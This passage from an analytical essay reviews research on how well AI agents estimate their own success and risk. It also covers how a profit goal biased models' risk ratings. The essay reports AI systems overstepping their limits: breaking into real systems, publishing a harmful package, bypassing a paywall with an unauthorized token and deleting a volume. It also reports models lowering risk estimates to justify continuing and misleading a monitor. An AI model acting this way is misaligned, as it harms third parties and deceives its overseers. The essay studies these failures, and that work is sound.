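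The prompt instructed the models to be more judicious after accepting a job and failing, because failure "indicates that you were overconfident". Some of the improvement may therefore come from following that instruction, though several models didn't improve even with it. Greater capability didn't guarantee better results, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Models also got no feedback on whether they could have done the jobs they declined, so they had less to learn from as they became more cautious.

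### How well the decisions fitted the probabilities

To check whether the models acted on their stated probabilities, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by how much money a model had at the time. In each group, they looked for the probability threshold that best separated accepted jobs from declined ones. These thresholds reproduced nearly all of each model's decisions.

They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the threshold p, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars, then

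p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

which rearranges to

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p)/p] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)].

With a threshold of 80%, for example, each dollar is worth a quarter as much as the one before. Economists call this *risk aversion*, and the formula produces it for any threshold above 50%. Every model was risk-averse at every level of wealth.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated probabilities, partly because every model's u increased with wealth. But u would increase for any set of decisions, because the factor (1 − p)/p is positive for any threshold between 0% and 100%. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the thresholds fit the decisions, and the researchers chose the thresholds to fit those same decisions. For a model that accepts 95% of jobs, a threshold of zero would reproduce 95% of its decisions. The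 good fit is stronger evidence of rationality for a model like Sonnet 3.5, which declined about half the jobs.

The models probably earned more because they were risk-averse. A threshold well above 50% is too strict for a calibrated model, but it partly offsets inflated estimates. If a developer had forced Sonnet 3.5 to accept every job it rated above 50%, the model would probably have accepted more jobs and earned less. In Sun and colleagues' terms, its belief loss was large and its optimization residual was negative. The caution may also have come from the prompt, which told models to decline any job they were "not confident" about.

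### Asking after every step

An agent working on a task that takes dozens of steps can notice along the way that it is going badly. Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents do so on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing a reported problem in a real code repository. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, could each make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. Each model estimated its chance of fixing the problem after every call and again after submitting its work. The instructions said the researchers would judge it on the accuracy of these estimates and not on whether it succeeded.

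All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. By the end, four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off) were significantly better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail than they had been after their first step. Models that could reason before answering did no better than the others.

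The Sonnet models' estimates were most useful early on. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which made the estimates better at distinguishing successes from failures, as measured by AUROC. Confidence also kept rising, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail, and in the later steps AUROC fell below its starting value. Dozens of requests for a probability along the way did not correct this error, but AUROC recovered for some of the models when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished work.

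Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the opposite drift in newer models, but it was no more helpful. They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. A second agent built on the same model then read the record of the work up to a certain point and estimated the chance of success. Opus's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, while its real success rate was 27%. The estimates fell slightly more on runs that succeeded than on runs that failed, and AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. An average that moves towards the true success rate can therefore look like learning even when the estimates have become less useful for identifying failures.

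The second agent in this study was also overconfident, although it had no task to finish. This is evidence against the idea that overconfidence comes mainly from an agent trying to complete its own task. In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's solutions higher, by 19 points, so favouritism towards a model's own work can't explain the bias in both cases.

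Estimates made midway through a run may be poor because the agent may later change its plan. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five openly available models report their confidence at every step of long web research tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded, and AUROC was 0.60. At the end, average confidence was 65% and AUROC was 0.85. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so a probability stated halfway through could describe a plan that the agent later dropped. On command-line tasks, where earlier actions are harder to undo, agents changed course less often, and AUROC at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

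Li, Yu and colleagues also compared two ways of using an agent's confidence estimates. One restarts the task if confidence at the end is below 90%. The other makes the agent stop and rethink whenever its confidence drops below 80% during the run. Restarting gave more accurate answers for a similar number of steps. It suits research tasks, where a failed attempt only wastes time, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose agent had to judge a single irreversible step before taking it.

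Discussion between agents can also raise their confidence. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), stated confidence rose by 5.5 points during deliberations that reached the right answer and by 10.5 points during those that reached a wrong one. The agents that were wrong ended with stated confidence close to 90%.

### Whether newer models are less overconfident

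The table shows by how many percentage points the estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' study exceeded the real success rates. The first estimate came from an agent that could read the code but had not seen an attempted solution. The others came from agents that reviewed the finished solution, some with instructions to look for bugs.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before the attempt | Ordinary review | Review looking for bugs |
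|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 | +39 | +26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 | +55 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 | +34 | +20 |

Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, much as listing the weaknesses in their own case helped the students Babcock and colleagues studied. But it lowered GPT's estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so subtracting a constant from every estimate would have worked about as well. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for bad solutions than for good ones, though with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

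More recent results look better at first. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to state their confidence before attempting two sets of command-line tasks, and ran each task 32 times to measure the true success rate precisely. The last column of the table shows how much a model would overestimate its success rate if it always stated 100%.

| Model and tasks | Tasks solved | Overestimate | Largest possible |
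|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, easier set | 73% | 13 points | 27 points |
| Tmax-9B, easier set | 55% | 22 points | 45 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, easier set | 42% | 38 points | 58 points |
| GLM-5.2, harder set | 62% | 15 points | 38 points |
| Tmax-9B, harder set | 32% | 24 points | 69 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, harder set | 22% | 41 points | 78 points |

GLM-5.2 is a leading open model, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. GLM-5.2 has the smallest overestimates, but it also solves the most tasks and so has the least room to overestimate. As a share of the largest possible error, the overestimates of GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B are about equal on the easier set, and Tmax-9B's are slightly smaller on the harder one. Higher success rates could also explain some of the apparent progress in newer models. If a model's estimate stays at 90% while its success rate rises from 40% to 80%,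 its overconfidence shrinks even though it has not become better at predicting its own success.

*AgentTime* (2026) asked coding agents, after they had finished a program, to predict their scores on hidden tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points, and their predictions were only weakly related to how well they had done on each task. In a version that asked for the prediction in a separate turn, GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its scores, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. But on one program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both recognized that the work had gone badly and still predicted about 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

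Overconfidence can also be extreme when the work is at the edge of what a model can do. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model gave these an average probability of 62% and solved 9 of them, or 10%. Stating 50% for every problem would have produced a better Brier score.

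The request may have inflated the model's estimates, because it did not allow any below 50%. The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Under the terms of the contract experiment, accepting all 87 problems would have lost $69, and accepting only the 17 would have lost $9. A mathematician with limited time could use these estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to judge whether an attempt is likely to succeed.

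Overconfidence therefore persists, and it is hard to say how much it has shrunk. Opus 5 is the clearest exception, and its result fits the improvement that Barkan and colleagues saw across Claude models, but the estimates from Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 were both well above their true scores. These studies used different tasks and collected estimates at different points in the work, so comparing their figures can't establish a trend. None of them repeated the contract experiment.

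### Training on failures

An agent that learns from its failures within a conversation loses what it learned when the conversation ends. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to retain such lessons. The model carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation and stated its chance of success at every step. During training, Hathidara scored each probability against the final outcome, using a quadratic rule in most versions.

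After training, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the model still completed about 20% of its tasks. Much of the change came from the model learning that it usually failed, and its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. It also got better at recognizing from the first step which tasks it couldn't complete, with first-step AUROC rising from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. It did not get better at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. This kind of training could help an agent decide which tasks to accept, but it is less useful for deciding whether to stop once the agent has started.

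### No agent without a number

Barkan and colleagues' experiments can't show whether stating a probability improved the models' decisions, because every model that made a decision also had to state a probability, according to the prompts for all three experiments in the appendices. Models attempted tasks without stating a probability only when the researchers were measuring which Python tasks each model could solve, and those attempts involved no decision. In the SWE-bench experiment, every agent gave estimates throughout, so the results can't show whether interrupting the agents for estimates helped or harmed their work.

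The missing test would be easy to run. Another copy of each model could work through the same 512 sequences, with the same feedback, but answer only "yes" or "no". If the copy earned as much as the original, stating a probability had revealed the model's optimism without changing it. Lower earnings for the copy would mean that writing the number down had made the original more careful. The copy could also earn more, for instance if writing "90%" commits a model to accepting.

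*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering the question, because it compares a system that states its confidence with an ordinary agent that does not evaluate itself. The system's agent states its confidence at every step, explains its doubts, and keeps both in its context for later steps. If its confidence falls below a set level, it has to generate new options that address those doubts. Zhang and colleagues report that the system performed better on household, shopping and research tasks. But it also adds written doubts and extra attempts, and either could produce the gain without the stated confidence.

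## A profit goal that changes how models rate a risk

The coding agents overestimated their chances of success, but the contract experiment didn't vary their goal, so it can't show whether a goal caused the overconfidence. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested models on the same documents with and without an instruction to maximize profit. With the instruction, the models rated the same risks as less severe and less often recommended telling the company's board about them.

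### One added paragraph

Each model played an AI assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products with sales of about $85 million a year. It read one of three documents, each containing a warning sign and some reassurance from one of the company's own experts:

- Recorded safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. The safety coordinator noted that four was still below the company's threshold of five for telling the board.
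- Near misses were far more frequent on the third shift than on the other two. The safety manager put this down to that shift's good habit of reporting them.
- The mean eye-irritation score of a new bathroom cleaner fell exactly on the border of a stricter hazard class. The regulatory manager relied on the median, which was lower.

The model then filled in a form. It rated each finding's severity as high, medium or low, chose an action, and recorded whether the matter needed the board's attention and how urgently.

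The baseline prompt gave no objective. The main condition added a paragraph stating that the primary objective was to maximize profitability and warning against both escalating routine variation and missing serious risks. A third condition also stated the costs of each mistake. Each of the eight models handled every combination of the three documents and three conditions 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials.

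The profit paragraph reduced the share of replies that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%, and raised the share that accepted the expert's reassurance by 6.8 percentage points. With the costs spelled out, 66.0% of replies recommended telling the board, and acceptance rose by 5.4 points. Models rated a finding as low severity 0.3% of the time without a profit goal, and more often under both versions of the goal.

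The effect varied widely between models. Under the main profit paragraph, the rate of accepting the reassurance rose by 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and by over 15 points for xAI's Grok 3 Mini. DeepSeek-R1 shifted by about 12 points, but only when the prompt did not spell out the costs. ByteDance's Seed 1.6 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 responded mainly when the prompt did spell them out. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a large Qwen3 model hardly changed. With so few models tested, the average effect in other models is uncertain, and the result from one of the paper's five statistical methods is consistent with no general effect. The models tested are also older, so a developer would have to test a current one separately.

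More reasoning may reduce the effect. In a follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when the model reasoned at high effort. This result is promising but tentative, because the follow-up used only 10 trials for each combination.

### A safety goal that changed nothing

The profit paragraph also contained the warning about escalating routine matters, which could have caused the shift by itself. A follow-up experiment removed that warning and tested a range of objectives on four models, with 360 trials for each.

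| Objective | Change in accepting the reassurance |
|---|---|
| Maximize efficiency | +9.7 points |
| Maximize growth | +9.7 points |
| Maximize profit | +8.3 points |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 points |
| Serve stakeholders | +6.4 points |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 points |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 points |
| Safety only | +0.6 points |

The first four changes were statistically significant, and the next three narrowly missed significance. Because an equally strong safety goal had no effect, So concludes that the direction of the goal matters.

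The table supports a weaker conclusion. A safety goal did not make models more cautious than the baseline, as it should have if they simply favoured whatever goal they were given. The models may already have treated safety as their job when the prompt gave no objective, so stating the goal could change little. The estimate for safety is also uncertain by about six points in either direction. "Reasonable diligence" is hardly a profit motive, yet it shifted the answers nearly as much as profit did, so any businesslike objective may make a model more willing to trust the company's expert. That would be worse for developers than a problem confined to the word "profit", since most agents have some objective in their prompt. Adding safety to the profit goal did not clearly help.

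### Moving the threshold or moving the estimate

A company's goals should affect when its staff call in the board. Suppose a needless board review does 1 unit of harm and an unreported hazard does 9. The assistant should then report anything with more than a 1/(1 + 9) = 10% chance of being a real hazard. If the company cares more about profit and counts a needless review as 2 units, the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 9), or about 18%. The assistant would then leave a problem with a 15% chance of being real unreported, without any error in reasoning. The fall from 74.4% to 60.5% therefore doesn't prove goal contamination.

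The change in severity ratings is harder to justify. How much a company wants to make money does not affect how dangerous a run of accidents is, just as the chance of a hazard in the example stays at 15% after the company changes its priorities. According to So, a goal that only moved the threshold for action would not have changed the severity ratings, and the profit goal therefore changed how the models perceived the risk.

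That conclusion is a little too strong, because the form did not define severity, and a model told to maximize profit might rate how severe a problem is for the business. So acknowledges this and treats escalation as the main result, but escalation is the measure most open to the threshold objection. A goal could also move the cutoffs between "high", "medium" and "low" without changing the model's estimate of the danger. Asking for the probability of a defined event, such as a serious injury in the next six months, would leave less room for either explanation.

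It is also unclear which ratings were right. The study deliberately used ambiguous documents, and the models may have been too cautious without a profit goal. Even so, a profit goal should not change the rating in either direction, because it provides no information about the accidents.

Language models did much of the scoring, with three of them deciding by majority vote whether each reply had accepted the reassurance. Hiding the tested models' reasoning from these judges barely changed the result (6.7 points instead of 6.8). In a sample of 100 replies, the judges agreed with two human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other. Judging errors are less of a concern for the severity ratings and board recommendations because the tested models entered those on the form themselves.

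### The form did not protect the assessment

On So's form, the severity rating came before the action and the recommendation to the board. The models therefore had to write an assessment before a decision, much as an agent would if it had to state a probability first. The profit goal still changed their assessments. Requiring an assessment first may not keep a goal from biasing the decision, because the goal can bias the assessment too.

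The models reasoned before filling in the form, so they may have settled on an action before they rated the risk. Moving the rating further up the form does little to prevent this, but asking for it before the model learns its goal might help more.

But the rating may still have helped. Every condition required a rating, so the experiment can't show whether the profit goal would have had a larger effect without one. None of the studies discussed here varies both an agent's goal and whether the agent has to state a probability. So's experiment varied the goal but always asked for a rating. Sun and colleagues varied whether a model could see its own probability, but gave it no goal beyond the stated costs.

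The missing experiment needs four groups: with and without a profit goal, and with and without a request for a probability. If the request halves the 13.9-point fall in board recommendations, about 1,400 trials per group would give a good chance of detecting it. According to So, rerunning the original 3,600 trials would cost about $123. At the same price per trial, the four groups would cost under $200. Adding two groups in which the models think about the risk for just as long, but don't state a number, would bring the total to under $300.

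### Whether this is motivated reasoning

In psychology, *motivated reasoning* is thinking that aims at a conclusion the person already wants. To look for it in models, So had GPT-4o mini classify their written reasoning. More than 99% of the reasoning acknowledged the risk, with or without the profit goal. With the profit goal, the share that cited financial reasons to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%. The share that cited them to support escalation, for example because an investigation costs less than a lawsuit, fell from 56.0% to 46.1%.

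This fits motivated reasoning, but part of the effect could come from models openly applying a higher threshold for investigating. A model that writes that an investigation isn't worth the cost may be giving its real reason. The lower severity ratings are better evidence of motivated reasoning because the cost of an investigation doesn't affect how serious an accident is.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four political opinion studies, originally done with people, using ten models. In one of the original studies, people read about an energy law, and those who were told they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. Across the four studies, no model's answers had a strong positive correlation with people's answers, and some models declined to answer so often that the researchers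 left them out of many comparisons.

This is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning in models than it seems. Most of the runs gave the model no political identity, so there was little party loyalty for a reminder to trigger. The comparison also tests whether models respond as people do, and a goal could bias a model's judgment without producing the human pattern. Wishful thinking in people is therefore a poor guide to how large this bias is in an agent, or when it will appear.

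### From 12% to 8%

A small bias in a risk estimate can have a large effect when a rule depends on that estimate. Suppose an agent may act only if the risk of serious harm is below 10%. That limit makes sense if causing the harm is nine times as bad as stopping needlessly. The evidence supports a risk of 12%, but the agent's goal of finishing its task lowers its stated estimate to 8%, so the rule allows it to act.

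The true expected loss is 0.12 × 9 = 1.08 for acting and 0.88 × 1 = 0.88 for stopping, so the agent should have stopped, and its regret is 0.20. All of that regret is belief loss. The optimization residual is zero because the action was optimal for the stated probability. The log shows a stated risk below the limit, followed by a permitted action.

The same four-point error would not have changed the decision if the estimate had been further from the limit. An agent that writes 26% instead of 30% still has to stop, and one that writes 2% instead of 6% could have acted anyway. An agent with an incentive to proceed therefore gains from understating a risk only when that risk is near the limit.

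A reviewer can't spot the error in a single entry, because Yamin and colleagues found that repeating a request typically moved models' stated probabilities by 9 or 10 points. The error would eventually show up in outcomes, since 12% of the actions rated at 8% would go wrong. But a reviewer would need about 400 such actions for an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart, and by then about 48 of them would have caused serious harm. A cluster of estimates just under 10% would be an earlier warning.

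### A model that lowered its estimate when challenged

Something similar happened with a real model. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 outside computers installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

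Anthropic later replayed the transcript up to various points and questioned the model. At one point, before the model acted, it was asked for the probability that its target was real and said 5%. The questioner pointed out that the model had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. Without any new evidence, the model reconciled its estimate with its planned action by calling the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowering it to 1% or 2% at most.

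The same pattern appeared in other replays. When the model conceded some chance of real harm and then had to explain why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

The researchers also tried a version of separate-context elicitation, showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident in isolation and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions came with a clear statement that the system was real.

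That gap overstates the bias. The original model had been told that it was in a simulation, which is legitimate evidence, and nobody had asked it to classify each output. A second incident allows a fairer comparison, because in it an unreleased research model spent a long stretch working out whether its surroundings were real. That model read 31% of the evidence from that stretch as pointing to the real internet, while fresh copies read 66% of it that way. The model and its copies still had different context, but they were considering the same question.

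These incidents were not controlled experiments, and Anthropic was studying its own models, largely with other language models as graders. Mythos 5 was never given the same evidence without a task to finish, so the task may not be what biased it, and it may have continued with a plan simply because it had started one. In simulated tests, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2.

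### Whether the written reasons drove the action

Asking an agent for a probability makes more sense if what it writes affects what it does. The incidents give evidence both ways.

What Mythos 5 wrote about its situation seemed to have little effect on what it did. The researchers returned to the point just before it committed to uploading the package and edited the preceding output to make the target look more real. The share of replies in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet made it abandon its planned route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the runs.

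The research model responded much more to what was in its own reasoning. Late in the incident, it recognized a real company and stopped attacking it. When the researchers reran that moment, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. When they started its reasoning with a sentence asserting that the situation was real, it backed off every time. With a sentence asserting that the internet was simulated, it never did. A written belief can therefore change an action. But these were firm assertions supplied by the researchers, and an agent's own estimate of "5%" does not influence it in the same way.

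A model's answers also depend on who it is told will read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when the question included a promise that the answer would stay private. Tools for interpreting its internal activity found weak signs of occasional doubts that did not appear in its answers, though such tools can produce false readings.

Biased reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when Mythos 5's reasoning was visible and about 50% when it was hidden. The claim that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too. A probability stated in a log could likewise mislead anyone who reads it before looking at the evidence, which is one argument for getting the estimate from a separate source.

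### Being right without being allowed

Some harmful actions don't come from a wrong estimate. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee. In what appears to be one of these cases, Claude got around a paywall on vote data from the US state of Georgia by requesting an access token, which no person had authorized, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*. It obtained only total vote counts, not voter registration records.

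Claude could have been right about every relevant fact and still not have had permission to run the query. If asked beforehand, it could have correctly given a 99% chance that the query would work and a 0% chance that it would damage anything. The PocketOS agent guessed badly, but it also had a similar problem. Even if it had been certain that the volume held only test data, it would still not have been asked to delete the volume.

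A developer could instead ask for the probability that an action is authorized, but that can go wrong. In another of the September incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target in its exercise. In one replay, the model put the probability that it was authorized at 95%, reasoning that it was taking part in an exercise with a set target. Yet when asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that the system belonged to a real company unconnected to the exercise. At 25%, going ahead is justified only if attacking an uninvolved company is less than three times as bad as needlessly abandoning an exercise.

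The researchers got better results when they asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system. The model answered every time that the authorization did not cover such a system. The question was leading, so some of those answers may only have been agreement with the questioner. Still, it made the model look for a specific grant of permission, which did not exist.

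Reruns with changed evidence support the same conclusion. A record showing that the company was real and years old hardly affected Opus 4.7, which engaged with the company's site in 67% of reruns with the record and 69% without it. A banner saying access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. An explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. The model already believed the company was real, so there was no error for a better estimate of that fact to correct.

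Even a clear limit can have less effect as a task goes on. When a harmful step came immediately after the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time. It stopped 55% of the time when it had worked for one turn since the reminder, and 40% after three turns. Nobody has tested whether a stated probability loses influence in the same way, but one written at the start of a long job may have little effect by the time the agent acts.

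## Taking the probability from outside the acting agent

A probability that an agent writes just before acting may already reflect the action it prefers. A developer can instead get the probability from a separate conversation, another model or a calculation, and give it to the agent. Several research groups have tried this, using sources that vary considerably in how separate they are from the agent. Even an accurate outside probability can change the agent's behavior in ways the developer didn't intend.

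### Correcting the agent's own number

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) studied agents that can gather more information before answering, at a penalty. In one task, the small open model Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 factual questions, many of them obscure, either from memory or after a search. A correct answer earned 1 point from memory but only γ points after a search, to represent the delay and expense of searching. The value of γ varied between 0.1 and 0.65 from question to question. Wrong answers earned nothing.

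Searching is the better choice when γ times the chance of being right after a search exceeds the chance of being right from memory. Qwen was right 22.6% of the time when it never searched and 57.8% when it always did. Suppose those are the chances for one question. If γ is 0.5, searching has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.578 = 0.289, which is more than 0.226, so the model should search. If γ is 0.3, the expected reward of searching falls to 0.173, so the model should answer from memory.

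Ding and colleagues put both chances in the prompt. To estimate the model's chance of answering correctly from memory, they asked the same model for its confidence and corrected that figure using its record on other questions. The correction replaces each stated confidence with roughly how often the model was right at that level, and a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected value. This cut the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029.

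An error of 0.618 at that level of accuracy suggests that the model's uncorrected confidence averaged around 84%. Searching was never worth more than 0.65 × 0.578 = 0.376, so without the correction, a model that relied on a figure like 84% would never search.

| How the model decided | Searched | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never searched | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always searched | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
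| Chose without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Chose after reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Chose after reasoning, given both chances | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Letting the model reason raised the reward by 0.039, and giving it the two probabilities raised it by another 0.010. With 1,000 questions, the second gain might be due to chance. But the model given the probabilities searched much more when the penalty for searching was small and less when it was large, while the model without them adapted only weakly to the penalty.

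In another task, the agent had to load a data file without knowing its format. It could test individual formatting features or just run its code, and every step reduced the reward. The probabilities came from a tiny separate model that had learned to guess formats from file names. They raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.240 for an untrained agent, and from 0.259 to 0.268 for agents trained on the task with reinforcement learning. The agent trained without the probabilities always tested something before running code, even when testing reduced the reward more than running code did. Its training examples contained the same link between file names and formats, but it never learned to use that link.

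The largest effect came from a toy problem with a prize in one of three boxes. Qwen followed the best strategy in 94% of games when it was given each box's probability and could reason. Without the probabilities, it fell to 23%, as expected, because it had no way to work them out. The more useful comparison is with the 20% it managed when it was given the probabilities but couldn't reason. As with GPT-5.5 in Sun and colleagues' experiments, the probabilities helped little when the model couldn't reason about what they implied.

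These comparisons don't include a model that states its own confidence before choosing. The gains therefore show that supplying a corrected number helps, but some of the benefit might come from having any number in the prompt.

### One model writes the beliefs and another acts

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into two models. The agents play text games in which they explore rooms, find objects and cook meals. At every step, a *belief model* updates a list of short claims about the game, such as where a key is, and gives each claim one of seven labels, including "confirmed", "probable", "doubtful" and "unknown". Its instructions forbid plans and recommendations. A *policy model* then reads the goal, the list and the latest observation, but not the rest of the history, and picks an action. Singh and colleagues trained the two models together by reinforcement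 learning.

Averaged over three kinds of game, the pair succeeded more often than a single trained model with the full history, by 14.5 percentage points when both used a 3-billion-parameter model and by 5.3 points when both used a 4-billion-parameter one. In the cooking games, though, the single 4-billion-parameter model won 75.5% of the time and the pair won 69.0%.

Unlike the single model, the pair has labels, and it also has a much shorter text to read. Other versions of the system help separate the effects of these two differences.

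| Version | Success, 3 billion parameters | Success, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single model with the full history | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Prose summary, summarizer left untrained | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| Labeled claims, belief model frozen | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Labeled claims, two labels only | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Labeled claims, all seven labels | 72.8% | 79.3% |

Agents that worked from a summary did far worse than agents with the full history, so shortening the text doesn't explain the gain. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap of 33 to 34 points between the summary and the full system to the loss of uncertainty, but the summarizer also lacked the full system's training. Comparing the summarizer with the frozen belief model is fairer, since neither learned during the games. The belief model's labeled claims did 11 to 12 points better than the summary, though some of that may come from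 presenting the facts as a list.

The clearest test of the labels reduces them to "confirmed" and "unknown". With only these two labels, the smaller system lost 4.5 points and the larger one lost 14.0. The larger system's loss was greater than its whole advantage over the single model, while the smaller system kept about two-thirds of its advantage. There was no trained version with unlabeled claims, so the full effect of labeling is unknown.

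The labels helped even though they were poor probabilities. Singh and colleagues gave each label a nominal probability and scored it with a version of the Brier score. The score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over a game, still worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Much of the error comes from counting "unknown" as a probability of zero, when the instructions define it as having no evidence. In the early steps, 68% of the claims marked "unknown" were true. "Confirmed" was reliable, with at least 95% of those claims true.

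The policy model could learn from experience how much weight to give each label, so "possible" didn't have to mean 50%. A supervisor who applied a fixed threshold to the same labels wouldn't have that training, so the labels would have to match the probabilities they appear to express.

### What a supplied number changes

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how untrained models make decisions when the prompt includes a probability. It used the same four diagnosis tasks and the same models as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. It made each decision from the patient's details alone, then with its own estimate from a separate conversation added, then with the true probability added, and then with the penalties for each error and for deferring stated. The prompt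 introduced both kinds of probability in the same words, so a model couldn't tell that one of them was its own.

For each version, Yamin and colleagues worked out which relative losses would best explain a model's choices. They then counted how many of those choices minimized the expected loss, given the relevant probability.

| Model | Patient details only | Own estimate added | True probability added | Costs stated |
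|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 73.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 76.7% |

The models' own estimates made their choices almost as consistent as the true probabilities did. But each column uses costs fitted to the choices in that column, so a model that consistently applied a bad threshold would still score 100%. The earlier study of these tasks found that the models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities, so a model that followed those probabilities exactly would lose that information and could even make worse decisions.

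It matters more whether the decisions caused less loss. Yamin and colleagues plot the change in loss case by case for the true probability and for the stated costs, but they don't average it. They give no loss figures for the models' own estimates, so we can't tell from the study whether giving a model its own estimate improves its decisions.

Supplying a probability changes how a model weighs its options as well as what it believes. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much the loss should fall if the true probability replaced the model's estimate and nothing else changed. The correlation between predicted and actual reductions was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 once they allowed for a change in how the model implicitly weighed deferring against a wrong diagnosis. With a probability in the prompt, models acted as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. Some models had deferred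 almost every time when the prompt gave no probability.

For a coding agent, deferring means stopping to ask a person. If an agent is told that a deletion is 90% likely to affect only staging, and it then acts without asking, an accurate probability could lead to more deletions. A developer who supplies a probability should also supply the threshold for asking, or have code enforce it.

Asking for the probability in a separate conversation did have one clear benefit. When Yamin and colleagues mentioned the costs while asking for it, three of the four models gave probabilities that captured less of the information reflected in their decisions.

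### Letting a program make the choice

Models may be better at estimating probabilities than at choosing actions. If so, a program could use their estimates to choose the actions. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, built what they call Bellman language models, in which a program works out the best move in recurring situations and leaves the rest to the language model.

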